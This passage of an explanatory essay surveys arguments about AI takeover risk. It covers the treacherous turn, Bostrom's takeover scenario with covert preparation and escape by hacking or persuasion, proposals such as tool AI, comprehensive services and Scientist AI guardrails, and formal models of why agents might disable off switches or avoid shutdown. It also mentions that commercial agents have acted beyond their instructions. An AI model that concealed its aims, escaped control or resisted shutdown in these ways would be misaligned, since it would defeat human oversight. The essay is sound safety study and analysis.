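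Suppose the system supplies all the effort to improve itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and the first doubling takes a year. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and the system is eight times as intelligent after three years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and the system is only four times as intelligent after three years. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, each doubling takes half as long as the last, like the ever-faster redesigns in Good's explosion. The formula then gives infinite intelligence at two years, though a real system would hit physical limits first. The dispute about speed is therefore about recalcitrance, which nobody has measured.

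Yudkowsky compared the crossover to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. They added material slowly and steadily, but the reaction changed character once each fission caused more than one further fission on average. Yudkowsky likewise saw a huge difference between an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements and one that leads to 1.0006. At the lower rate, a single improvement sets off a chain that stops after about 1,700, while at the higher rate the chain can continue indefinitely. His later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the returns on reinvesting intelligence in this way as an open problem.

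The formula also has a different kind of gap, because it treats intelligence as a single quantity. This implies that whatever improves a system's ability to do AI research also improves its ability to run a political campaign. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* describes the treatment of the nature of intelligence as the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument, and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon later built a full objection on a related point.

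### Cooperation while weak

An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi has reason to cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that once it expected more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". *Superintelligence* calls this the treacherous turn. Econlib (2016) published a numbered statement of the argument that includes an extreme version, in which misaligned systems give no sign of their real aims until they are nearly certain to win.

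If this is right, good behaviour in testing is weak evidence of good goals, because aligned and misaligned systems would both behave well. That makes the premise hard, but not impossible, to test. A system would probably become able to think of deceiving its operators before it became good at doing so, and they would notice its clumsy attempts.

A system could also pass every test without hiding anything. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine whose goal is to produce human smiles is at first so weak that it can do so only by being useful to people. Its goal stays the same, but the results change when it becomes powerful enough to make artificial smiles. A fairly narrow system could fail this way. Deliberate concealment requires more, because the system has to know that people are watching, predict what would alarm them and consistently avoid doing it. A system could have those particular skills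 and still be poor at engineering or mathematics.

### A lead large enough to keep

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Bostrom's nearest historical comparison was the United States between 1945 and 1949, when only it had nuclear weapons. It may have been able to stop any other country from building them, and Bertrand Russell, among others, advocated threatening or launching a first strike, but the United States did not do so. Bostrom thought an AI might be better placed to use such a lead because its parts need not have preferences of their own, whereas a government planning a coup has to worry about disloyal officers and informers.

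Of the five premises, this one depends most on generality, since people and their governments could respond in ways that a narrow system could not handle. Yudkowsky described general intelligence as humanity's ability to handle tasks that other species can't comprehend. People defeated lions by inventing weapons rather than growing better claws, so the contest no longer depended on claws. A machine with a comparable advantage over people might win in a way nobody had thought to defend against.

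*Superintelligence* opens with a similar claim, that humans owe their dominant position to abilities that other animals' brains lack. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised this claim in a review. In *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, one participant suggested that the decisive ability may have been more specific, such as storing and passing on information. AI systems can copy what they have learned exactly and almost instantly, so if that participant was right, machines might already have the most important human advantage without the rest of human intelligence.

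### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom allowed for a system that was good at only some things at first. He listed six strategically important tasks and said that a system that excelled enough at one of them had the corresponding "superpower". The right-hand column below combines his suggestions with some from the reading group.

| Superpower | What it would allow | How it might lead to the others |
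|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own design | Building in the missing abilities directly |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition | Arranging to be the system that human researchers choose to improve |
| Social manipulation | Winning human support, or persuading its guards to release it | Persuading AI researchers to help |
| Hacking | Escaping confinement, taking over computers and infrastructure | Stealing money to pay for AI research |
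| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance systems | Selling inventions to pay for AI research |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence and services | Paying for AI research |

*Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary, explains that narrow skills can therefore produce other skills. Bostrom applied the same reasoning to types of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, from the same group, he held that a very fast mind, a very large collective and a mind of higher quality could each create the other two, so all three have the same "indirect reach".

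The claim is more convincing for some rows of the table than for others. A system that stole a billion dollars through superhuman hacking would still have to recognise that AI research was worth paying for, hire people to do it and avoid arrest, which it couldn't do if it could only hack. The participant who suggested this route paired the money with "human-comparable social manipulation", which is a second ability. Most of the routes thus start from a system with one outstanding ability and moderate competence at many other things, which is far below superintelligence but not narrow.

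People could instead supply the skills an AI lacked. Another participant worried about an AI that was unbeatable only at finance or war and was used by a hedge fund or a national military. The institution would already have lawyers, bank accounts and legal authority, and it might be reluctant to stop a system that was winning.

Bostrom combined the superpowers in a takeover scenario with four phases:

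- *Before the crossover.* Researchers build a "seed AI", which depends on them at first and gradually does more of the work of improving itself.
- *Recursive self-improvement.* It becomes better at designing AI than they are, and its intelligence rises rapidly. By the end of this phase it has all six superpowers.
- *Covert preparation.* It makes a long-term plan and conceals it. If people have confined it, it escapes by hacking or persuasion, then builds up resources.
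- *Overt implementation.* Once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly and removes whatever human opposition remains, perhaps with weapons it has designed.

In Bostrom's sequence, the AI acquires general ability in the second phase. Some restatements obscure this. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a university handout, begins with a "seed superintelligence" that can bring any resource on Earth under its control. This version assumes general ability from the start, so a reader who doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence can reject it on that basis alone. To reject Bostrom's own version, the same reader would also have to explain why a system that was merely excellent at AI research would not become a superintelligence.

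### Starting from skill at AI research

AI research is the most important of the narrow starting points because it can produce a more general system. Unlike the hacker, a system that improves AI also doesn't seem to need to convert its success into something else first.

A builder doesn't need to have the ability it is building. Samuel wrote a checkers program that beat him, so an AI that was bad at persuasion could in principle train a successor that was good at it. It would need suitable data and some way of measuring success. A computer can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds, whereas the results of advising a government may take years to appear and be hard to attribute to the advice. Automated research might therefore quickly improve the abilities it could measure and only slowly improve the rest. The argument would then depend on whether the resulting system needed the abilities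 in which it was weak.

Control could become harder during this stage without any AI resisting anyone, because developers want better models and would run the process themselves. The question of whether a narrow system could turn against its operators may therefore not arise until the system is no longer narrow.

The strength of this feedback today is partly a question of measurement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. The company has a commercial and political interest in how people see its progress. Its finding is compatible with AI doing much of the work. If writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project, and everything else has to wait for it, then making the coding instantaneous would still leave 60% of the original time, and progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace,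 AI would have to cut the total time in half, including time that researchers spend waiting for experiments to run.

The finding counts against the view that an intelligence explosion is already well under way. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the same arithmetic allows large jumps as the last bottlenecks disappear. Automating the work that takes 90% of research time would make research ten times as fast, and automating 95% would make it twenty times as fast. But even a sustained doubling would not by itself be an explosion, which would require each gain in speed to bring the next one sooner.

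### The argument restated in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, and "it" is a superintelligence built with anything like current methods. They define a superintelligence as an AI much better than any human at almost every problem that involves predicting what will happen or steering events towards a chosen outcome.

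The main change in the argument since 2008 is its account of where the bad goal comes from. Omohundro and Bostrom often imagined programmers giving a machine a goal, such as winning at chess or making paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that developers grow modern AI systems through training and don't understand what results. They compare training to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners. A trained system might similarly end up with preferences that are related to its training but that nobody intended or foresaw. This offers a reason why a system would have a bad goal, which the orthogonality thesis did not, though critics can reply that developers, unlike evolution, correct their models deliberately.

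*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws its conclusion about a system that is general by definition, but its central story begins with a less capable one. A company trains a model called Sable, which escapes before it is superintelligent. Sable does not immediately build a smarter successor, because it can't be sure that the successor would share its goals. Here two of Bostrom's instrumental goals, goal-content integrity and cognitive enhancement, conflict, which weakens the assumption that a misaligned AI would improve itself as fast as it could. Sable instead gains money, human helpers and computing power, and only later becomes superintelligent. The story therefore requires broad competence, though not superiority in every domain, at the moment control is lost, since Sable has to be competent at fraud, persuasion and biology, and to deal with whatever people do in response.

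### If progress is gradual and shared

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the idea that one system would race ahead of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange that the two began in 2008. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, spread over many organisations that trade with and copy one another. A firm with a slightly better method would gain only a slight advantage before its rivals caught up. In his view, nobody would then obtain a decisive strategic advantage, and people would have time to notice problems and fix them.

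Bostrom took the point about rivals seriously. He looked at six military and space technologies from the Cold War, including the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, and found that the gap between the leader and the next country ranged from one to 60 months. He concluded that if AI improved slowly, several projects would probably go through the transition to superintelligence at the same time.

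The outcome is harder to predict at a moderate pace. Bostrom imagined a project that takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with a rival six months behind. The leader takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish. It reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while the rival, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. A six-month lead that looks modest at the start may therefore be decisive by the end, even though the rival follows the same path. The example depends on progress speeding up sharply near the end, which Hanson would dispute.

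Slow progress also gives people time only if they can see what is happening. In a later online discussion, Yudkowsky described "slow motion doom" as a period in which an AI improves its position while completely concealing any hostile action. This reply depends on the concealment working. If many imperfect systems were in use for years, people would probably catch some of them and learn from the failures.

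A stronger reply does not assume a single winner. Even if competition between AI companies prevents any one system from dominating the others, people may not control any of them. Rival systems might expose each other's misbehaviour, or they might gain more by bargaining with each other at humanity's expense. Bostrom admitted that the presence of other powerful agents complicates his account of convergent goals in ways that nobody fully understands. With several systems, the argument also requires less generality of each one, because a group can have a range of abilities that no member has. One system could be good at hacking and another at finance, provided that something such as a shared interest or a human employer made them work together.

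## Proposals to leave out agency or generality (from 2012)

Bostrom's takeover scenario involves an AI with broad abilities, goals of its own and the means to act on them. If loss of control depends on that combination, developers could prevent it by leaving out part of it. Several writers have proposed ways to do this since 2012. Most would keep generality, because it makes AI useful for many things, and remove some part of agency. The main objection to all these proposals is that people would have strong reasons to put the missing part back.

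### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his objections was that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent. He thought such an agent would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had tried to give it good goals, and he put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 highly qualified people had checked the design.

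Karnofsky suggested Google Maps as a better model. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one to a driver, who can ignore it. He called this kind of program a tool and said it differs from an agent in one step. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well.

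Karnofsky proposed a "tool-AGI" that could plan in any domain but would not act. He thought this should be the default picture of AGI because nearly all existing software could run as a tool. He distinguished it from an AI that people confine and question, which is still an agent and might try to escape. He thought a tool-AGI would have no motive to escape or deceive anyone, although it might misunderstand a question.

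Karnofsky also responded to some objections. He argued that a tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it rather than collect it itself, and that a tool could take part in improving AI if the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. Some people had told him that a team racing for power would build an agent anyway. He answered that programmers that reckless would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so they would have to be stopped by security measures.

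Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that showing someone a plan is harder than it sounds. When a chess computer recommends a move, the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool-AGI reported that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, people might have no way to check. They would have to either trust it or require explanations they could understand. But a program that searches for good explanations selects them for their effect on the listener, so it needs a standard for which effects are good.

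Yudkowsky borrowed an example from an online commenter in which someone asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it answers that death is certain and close. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no treatment cost and makes the program's prediction accurate. Scoring the answer by how well things turn out for the patient doesn't solve the problem either, since a useful lie might then score better than the truth.

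Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, addressed part of this by distinguishing advice optimised for its results if followed from advice optimised to get people to follow it. Suppose a treatment cures 80% of the people who take it, and nobody recovers without it. An honest description persuades half of patients to take it, and an exaggerated one persuades all of them. If a program scores treatments on the assumption that patients take them, this one gets 80% however the program describes it. If the program instead scores its messages by the share of patients cured, the honest description gets 40% and the exaggerated one 80%, so only this second method rewards manipulation. Drexler accepted that competition might still favour advice people find appealing over advice that is good for them. His distinction also doesn't help anyone check the claim about the protein.

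Neither Yudkowsky's objections nor Drexler's answer depends on whether the system is an agent in the everyday sense. Yudkowsky claimed that building a tool safely would take much the same expertise as building an agent safely. He did not claim that tools would be as dangerous as agents, and he accepted that a tool might be the best design.

### The pressure to let tools act

Karnofsky thought advising people was the natural use of software. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without asking. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy without waiting for permission. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, developed this into an economic argument. A driver wants to reach the destination, and directions are only a means to that. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the program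 can never make decisions more than twice as fast while that person stays involved. The owner therefore gives up more by keeping the person involved as the software improves.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, but players later picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. Laws and fear of rare disasters could keep people involved in other decisions for longer, but he expected the pressure to remove them to persist.

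Gwern's less familiar argument is that agents would also become more intelligent than tools, because a program that chooses its own actions can choose what to learn from. Hardly any random movements of a robot arm would end with it gripping an object, so a program that studied only a collection of such movements could learn little about gripping. An agent could try a movement, see how close it came and try a better one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

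Language models are partial evidence against this. They acquired a very wide range of abilities by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything, which is roughly how a tool-AGI would learn. Developers have since made them better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts. So Gwern may have been wrong about the source of broad ability but right about how to improve performance on hard tasks. He also noted that the language model GPT-3 could play the part of an agent by imitating text, which weakens the idea that a system will have no agency unless somebody builds it in.

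A tool might also recommend that it be used as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of the resources available to the person asking it for a plan. It may be the best one, so a tool that ranks plans accurately could put first a plan in which it acts as an agent. This requires no desire for freedom, and the user can refuse. But the user asked because they wanted the best plan, and they may have competitors who will accept such plans from their own tools.

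### Many services and no single agent

In his report, written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler allowed AI to act but left out the unified agent that acts on everything. He expected broad ability to come from a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job. He called this model comprehensive AI services, and said that "comprehensive" meant effectively the same as "general" in AGI. He described general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, and counted a collection of services as generally intelligent if it could create another service.

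Suppose coffee growers want to identify a new leaf disease from photographs, and no existing service does this. Something like the following would happen:

1. A conversational service finds out what they want, asking for example whether missing a sick plant is worse than a false alarm.
2. Another service turns their answers into a technical specification.
3. A matching service looks for existing services that do something similar.
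4. A development service adapts the closest match, using photographs of the new disease.
5. Separate services test the result and look for faults in it, and people decide whether it does what they asked.
6. Growers use the finished classifier. Their experience goes back to the developers, who produce a better version.

Drexler suggested a mathematical method for the matching step. A computer represents each task and each service as a list of numbers, or vector, arranged so that similar ones point in similar directions. It can then compare two vectors, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

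similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. If the growers' request is (4, 3) and a service for tomato diseases is (3, 4), the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. For a translation service at (−3, 4), the similarity is 0, so the system would start with the tomato service. Real vectors have tens to thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

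The resulting classifier can only classify leaves. It doesn't contain the system that built it, and that system has not modified itself. The same arrangement could improve AI research, so Drexler's model allows for an intelligence explosion without a self-improving agent. It also allows individual services to be superhuman and to know a great deal about the world. A translator might need to understand physics to translate a physics textbook, but its job is over when the text is finished. Drexler argued that a system with a task like this has no use for self-preservation or extra resources, and that training for efficiency would discourage it from spending effort on anything else.

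He thought competition would put less pressure on people to hand over the most important decisions than Gwern's argument implies. Missile defence and trading happen too fast for human approval, but strategic decisions usually leave time for it, and an AI that can make an excellent strategic decision can also give people excellent options to choose from. The US has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the plan includes very fast retaliation. Leaders could therefore keep choosing the strategy while machines carried out the urgent parts.

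In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He did not expect the arrangement to last. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure it is safe, but weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

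Ngo argued in part that many jobs don't divide neatly. To write his response to Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how to split that between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. Engineers could let the parts learn their own division of labour, which often works better than a human design, but people would then no longer know what each part was for. Ngo observed that if such parts counted as services, each lobe of the human brain would too.

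The services might also combine into an agent. Someone has to choose which services to use for a new task, and a program that did this well would need broad knowledge, skill at planning and enough time to follow a plan through. Ngo worried that such a program could use all the other services to pursue its own goal. Companies would have reasons to build one. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy or on how other AIs carry it out, the company may remove the executive and tell the system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

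Drexler acknowledges in his report that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. He also predicts that people will build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents them, partly because advanced services would make such agents easier to build. Loss of control therefore remains possible in his model, but people could get most of the benefits of AGI without the agent, and could use powerful AI services to help them manage any agents that appear. How much this helps depends on whether the services would be strong enough in time and whether their owners would use them that way.

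### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from a combination of three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act independently, generality is breadth and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. He would stop developers from building systems that are strong in all three, and would permit systems that are strong in one or two, with stricter safety requirements for two. In principle this leaves room for almost everything people use AI for today. The table gives a system of each kind:

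| Strong in | Example | Main limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Robot vacuum cleaner | Can only clean floors |
| Generality | Early chatbot that discusses anything, often wrongly | Bad at most tasks, and can't act |
| Intelligence | Chess engine | Affects only the board |
| Autonomy and intelligence | Self-driving taxi | Can't deal with anything except driving |
| Autonomy and generality | Early AI agent that attempts any errand and usually fails | Its own mistakes |
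| Generality and intelligence | Expert-level model that only answers questions | Needs someone to act on its answers |
| All three | Agent that can do most of a skilled professional's work unsupervised | Whatever precautions people have taken |

The taxi is the best example in support of Aguirre's scheme. It could kill its passengers, but it could not respond if the company withdrew its licence and sent staff to collect it, because it lacks the generality to cope with countermeasures from outside its domain. The weak agent could try to respond, by copying its files or writing to a lawyer, but it would probably do this badly.

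The scheme does less well with a narrow system in a critical role. Wiener's missile-launching machine is autonomous and highly competent but not general, so it has only two of the three properties, yet it could still destroy a country before anyone intervened. Aguirre could reply that existing weapons rules should cover it, and that a general system threatens control in many more ways. But then the three properties together describe the systems that could stay out of control, and other systems could also cause a catastrophe.

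The expert model that only answers questions may take little work to make autonomous. A programmer can connect it to a web browser and a command line, run it in a loop and feed the result of each action back to it. It may do badly at first, but the programmer does not have to add any knowledge. A ban on the full combination would therefore have to control what people attach to a model after its release, as well as what its developers train. Aguirre also proposed a ceiling on the computing power used to train and run AI. This would be easier to check, since large data centres are hard to hide, but it would also exclude very large models that never act.

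Combining systems raises a similar problem. A question-answering model could direct a fleet of narrow autonomous machines, with each component inside the permitted range. Together they might still have all three properties, much as Drexler's services might under Ngo's overseer. A regulator would have to assess the whole combination, whose parts may belong to several companies.

### Scientist AI

Karnofsky's tool still searches for the action that would best achieve something. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed removing that search too. Their "Scientist AI" would try to explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The design keeps broad understanding, possibly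 at a superhuman level, but leaves out goals and nearly all means of acting on the world.

The design is Bayesian, which means that it weighs every plausible theory by how well it fits the evidence:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) ÷ P(D)

- P(T) is the probability of the theory before seeing the data.
- P(D | T) is how likely the data would be if the theory were true.
- P(D) is how likely the data are overall, counting every theory.
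- P(T | D) is the probability of the theory after seeing the data.

Suppose a pressure gauge in a chemical plant gives a high reading. There is a 90% prior chance that the gauge is faulty and a 10% chance that a pipe is blocked. A faulty gauge would produce such a reading 20% of the time, and a blocked pipe 90% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.18 and 0.09, so a faulty gauge is twice as likely as a blocked pipe, with a probability of two-thirds.

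Bengio and Cohen's team wanted to use such a system as a guardrail for AI agents. For example, an agent running the plant might propose to ignore the gauge and increase production. The chance of serious harm is 1% if the gauge is faulty and 60% if the pipe is blocked. Averaged over both theories, weighted by their probability, it is about 21%. If the operator had set a limit of 5%, the guardrail would block the action, whereas a system that used only the likelier theory, that the gauge is faulty, would allow it.

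The proposal also addresses the problem Gwern noticed with language models. A model that learns to continue human text can imitate the many people in that text who lie or seek power. A Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming that it is true. For example, it would try to explain why a politician denied something, and the denial might be true or false.

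No one yet knows whether this can be built at the scale of today's leading models, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to try. The calculation is easy for two theories, but a system weighing every plausible theory of an economy could only approximate it, and errors in the approximation might go unnoticed in the unusual cases where a guardrail matters. The guardrail is also there because someone is running an agent, so safety would depend on people using the guardrail and respecting the limit.

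A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone could use it to predict how much money each of a thousand actions would make, then have a simple program carry out the most profitable one. The combined system would pursue a goal even though the Scientist AI inside it had none. Removing goals from a model therefore addresses the risk that the model itself turns against people, but it doesn't stop people from adding goals afterwards.

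### What companies built instead

Drexler, like Bengio and Cohen's team, treats agency as more important than generality. They would accept a system that knew more than any human about everything, as long as no part of it pursued open-ended goals. Aguirre treats generality as one of three ingredients and would allow a competent autonomous system if it were narrow enough. The Scientist AI project would aim to build a superhuman system that only answers questions, which Aguirre's computing limit might forbid. Developers who followed Aguirre could sell autonomous trading programs without asking whether those programs had goals.

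The coding agents sold in 2026 are a fair test of the predictions in these proposals. A user describes a task, and the agent reads the files, makes a plan, edits the code and runs tests until it determines that the work is finished. Karnofsky was right that software can separate recommending an action from carrying it out, because users can often choose whether to approve each command or let the agent proceed. But someone who spends 30 seconds checking each of 200 commands will need 100 minutes, which may be longer than the agent takes to do the work, so users are tempted to stop checking, as Gwern described.

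Karnofsky also expected people to recognise that letting an AGI act was reckless. Today's AI agents fall short of most definitions of AGI, but companies routinely sell them even though some have acted well outside their instructions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, explains that AI companies want agents because their users do. It also makes the stronger claim that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that. Commercial products are poor evidence for this because companies deliberately train them to act. A better test would be a model whose developers trained it hard to solve difficult problems while trying to keep it passive.

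Drexler's predictions have a mixed record. He argued that packing every ability into one system would be needlessly complicated, but language models can translate, program and answer medical questions with a single set of learned parameters. Companies then specialised these general models for particular jobs, so in many cases generality came before specialisation. Some coding agents now divide a job among several copies of a model, each with a limited task. This looks like Drexler's division of labour, except that a single model often assigns the tasks and combines the results, as Ngo predicted.

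The jobs are still mostly bounded. An agent that has fixed a bug has no further use for the company's servers, which is a reason to worry less about it than about Omohundro's chess robot. However, the limit usually comes from the user's request rather than from the model, which could take on a much longer task if asked. A customer who likes an agent's bug fixes may next ask it to keep the whole website running, which is a task with no natural end.

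## Whether a narrow system has reason to resist shutdown (from 2016)

An agent with an open-ended task, such as keeping a website running, can't continue it once someone switches the agent off. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that this would give many agents a reason to resist shutdown. From 2016, researchers turned the argument into mathematical models simple enough to show what it assumes. None of the models assumes general intelligence. They require only that the agent has a goal, has a picture of the world that includes its own shutdown, and can make that shutdown more or less likely.

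### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, giving a person the chance to press the switch. Its goal is to do whatever is best for that person, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of old papers. Throwing them away is worth +10 to the owner if they are rubbish and −10 if they matter. The robot estimates a 60% chance that they are rubbish, and the owner knows whether they are.

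| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (60%) | Papers matter (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the owner | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the owner will press the switch only if the papers matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to defer as the value of deferring minus the value of the next best choice, here 6 − 2 = 4.

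The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9, a difference of 0.1. At 100% the difference is zero, because the robot no longer expects to learn anything from the owner's decision.

A robot that is certain it should act is still harmless if it believes the owner never makes mistakes. But suppose she judges the papers correctly with probability *q*. For the robot that is 60% confident, deferring is worth 10*q* − 4, which is better than acting at once only if *q* is above 60%. At 99% confidence, *q* would have to be above 99%. In this example, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only to someone more likely to be right than it is. A robot that is certain would disable the switch if there were any chance that the owner was wrong. Sometimes that is the right policy. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues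 point out, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

They concluded that designers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Too much uncertainty makes a robot useless, though, because it can't choose a sensible action to propose. They also assumed that the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, but kept the same basic situation.

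The game's most important assumption is that the robot is trying to do what is best for its owner. A robot whose goal was just an empty shelf would learn nothing useful from her decision, and her pressing the switch would only keep it from reaching that goal. If an empty shelf were worth 10 to this robot and it expected her to press the switch 40% of the time, deferring would be worth 6 and disabling the switch 10. Uncertainty about what people want therefore gives a machine reason to allow shutdown only if its goal already depends on what they want.

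### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their robot one particular goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what agents would do across all possible goals. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The rewards represent its goal, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent that starts there could do on average over many different goals:

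POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount rate. The closer it is to 1, the more the agent values later rewards.
- V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted.
- R(s) is the reward for the current state. The formula subtracts it because the agent can't change where it already is.
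- E means the average over possible sets of rewards.
- (1 − γ) ÷ γ stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, because the agent is stuck in one state, whose reward averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better one, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3.

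### The smallest case

The main theorem concerns very patient agents and implies that they tend to avoid shutdown if they could end up in several other places. Here, "tend to" means that, for any set of rewards, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle them among the states favour the region with more places to end up as favour the region with fewer.

In a simple example, an agent chooses one of four end states and stays there forever. One is shutdown, and the other three lie at the end of a corridor. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters of the possible goals, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

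Suppose a system can either shut down or stay on and reach any one of *n* other end states, and the rewards for all *n* + 1 end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that the best one requires avoiding shutdown is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% when *n* is 99.

This agent avoids shutdown without having a survival instinct, because shutdown is only one of several outcomes and, for most goals, isn't the best. The result also depends on the agent looking ahead. If it cared only about its next step, it would compare shutdown with the corridor, and equally many goals would favour each.

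Turner and colleagues applied the theorem to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts kill the player. If death leads to a "game over" state with nothing after it, most reward functions favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the usual score. A program that plays *Pac-Man* is extremely narrow, so an agent doesn't need to be general to have a reason to avoid dying within a game.

### Why a chess engine ignores its off switch

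An ordinary chess engine has no reason to resist shutdown, because its model contains only board positions and doesn't represent the engine being switched off. Making it better at chess would not change this.

Shutdown might easily become part of the environment a narrow system learns from. For example, suppose a program controls the cooling in a data centre and learns by trial and error. Operators switch it off after each temperature alarm, and it earns no reward until they restart it. If it could make alarms rarer by cooling the area around the sensors and neglecting everything else, it might learn to do so without representing the operators. But it would have no response if they came to switch it off for some other reason.

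Developers may be able to prevent this kind of learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who found that some learning methods can arrive at the same behaviour with interruptions as without them, provided that people don't interrupt too often.

The cooling program has to experience shutdowns before it can learn to avoid them. A language model has learned about servers and system administrators from text, so it could in principle infer from an email that someone was about to replace it, even if nothing similar had happened in its training. Knowledge of its own situation is the kind of breadth that matters for a system's motive to resist shutdown, and a system could have that knowledge while being bad at most other things.

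### Whether random goals tell us anything

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem covers only optimal policies, and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. This is a minor problem, because Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) to a wide range of decision procedures that someone could redirect from one outcome to another.

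With four end states, optimality matters little because the chance of shutdown comes from distributing the rewards at random, not from the agent's skill. If a careless agent picks at random between its two best options, shutdown is one of them half the time. The agent picks it in half of those cases, so it still ends up there only a quarter of the time. An agent that always chose the worst option would also choose shutdown a quarter of the time.

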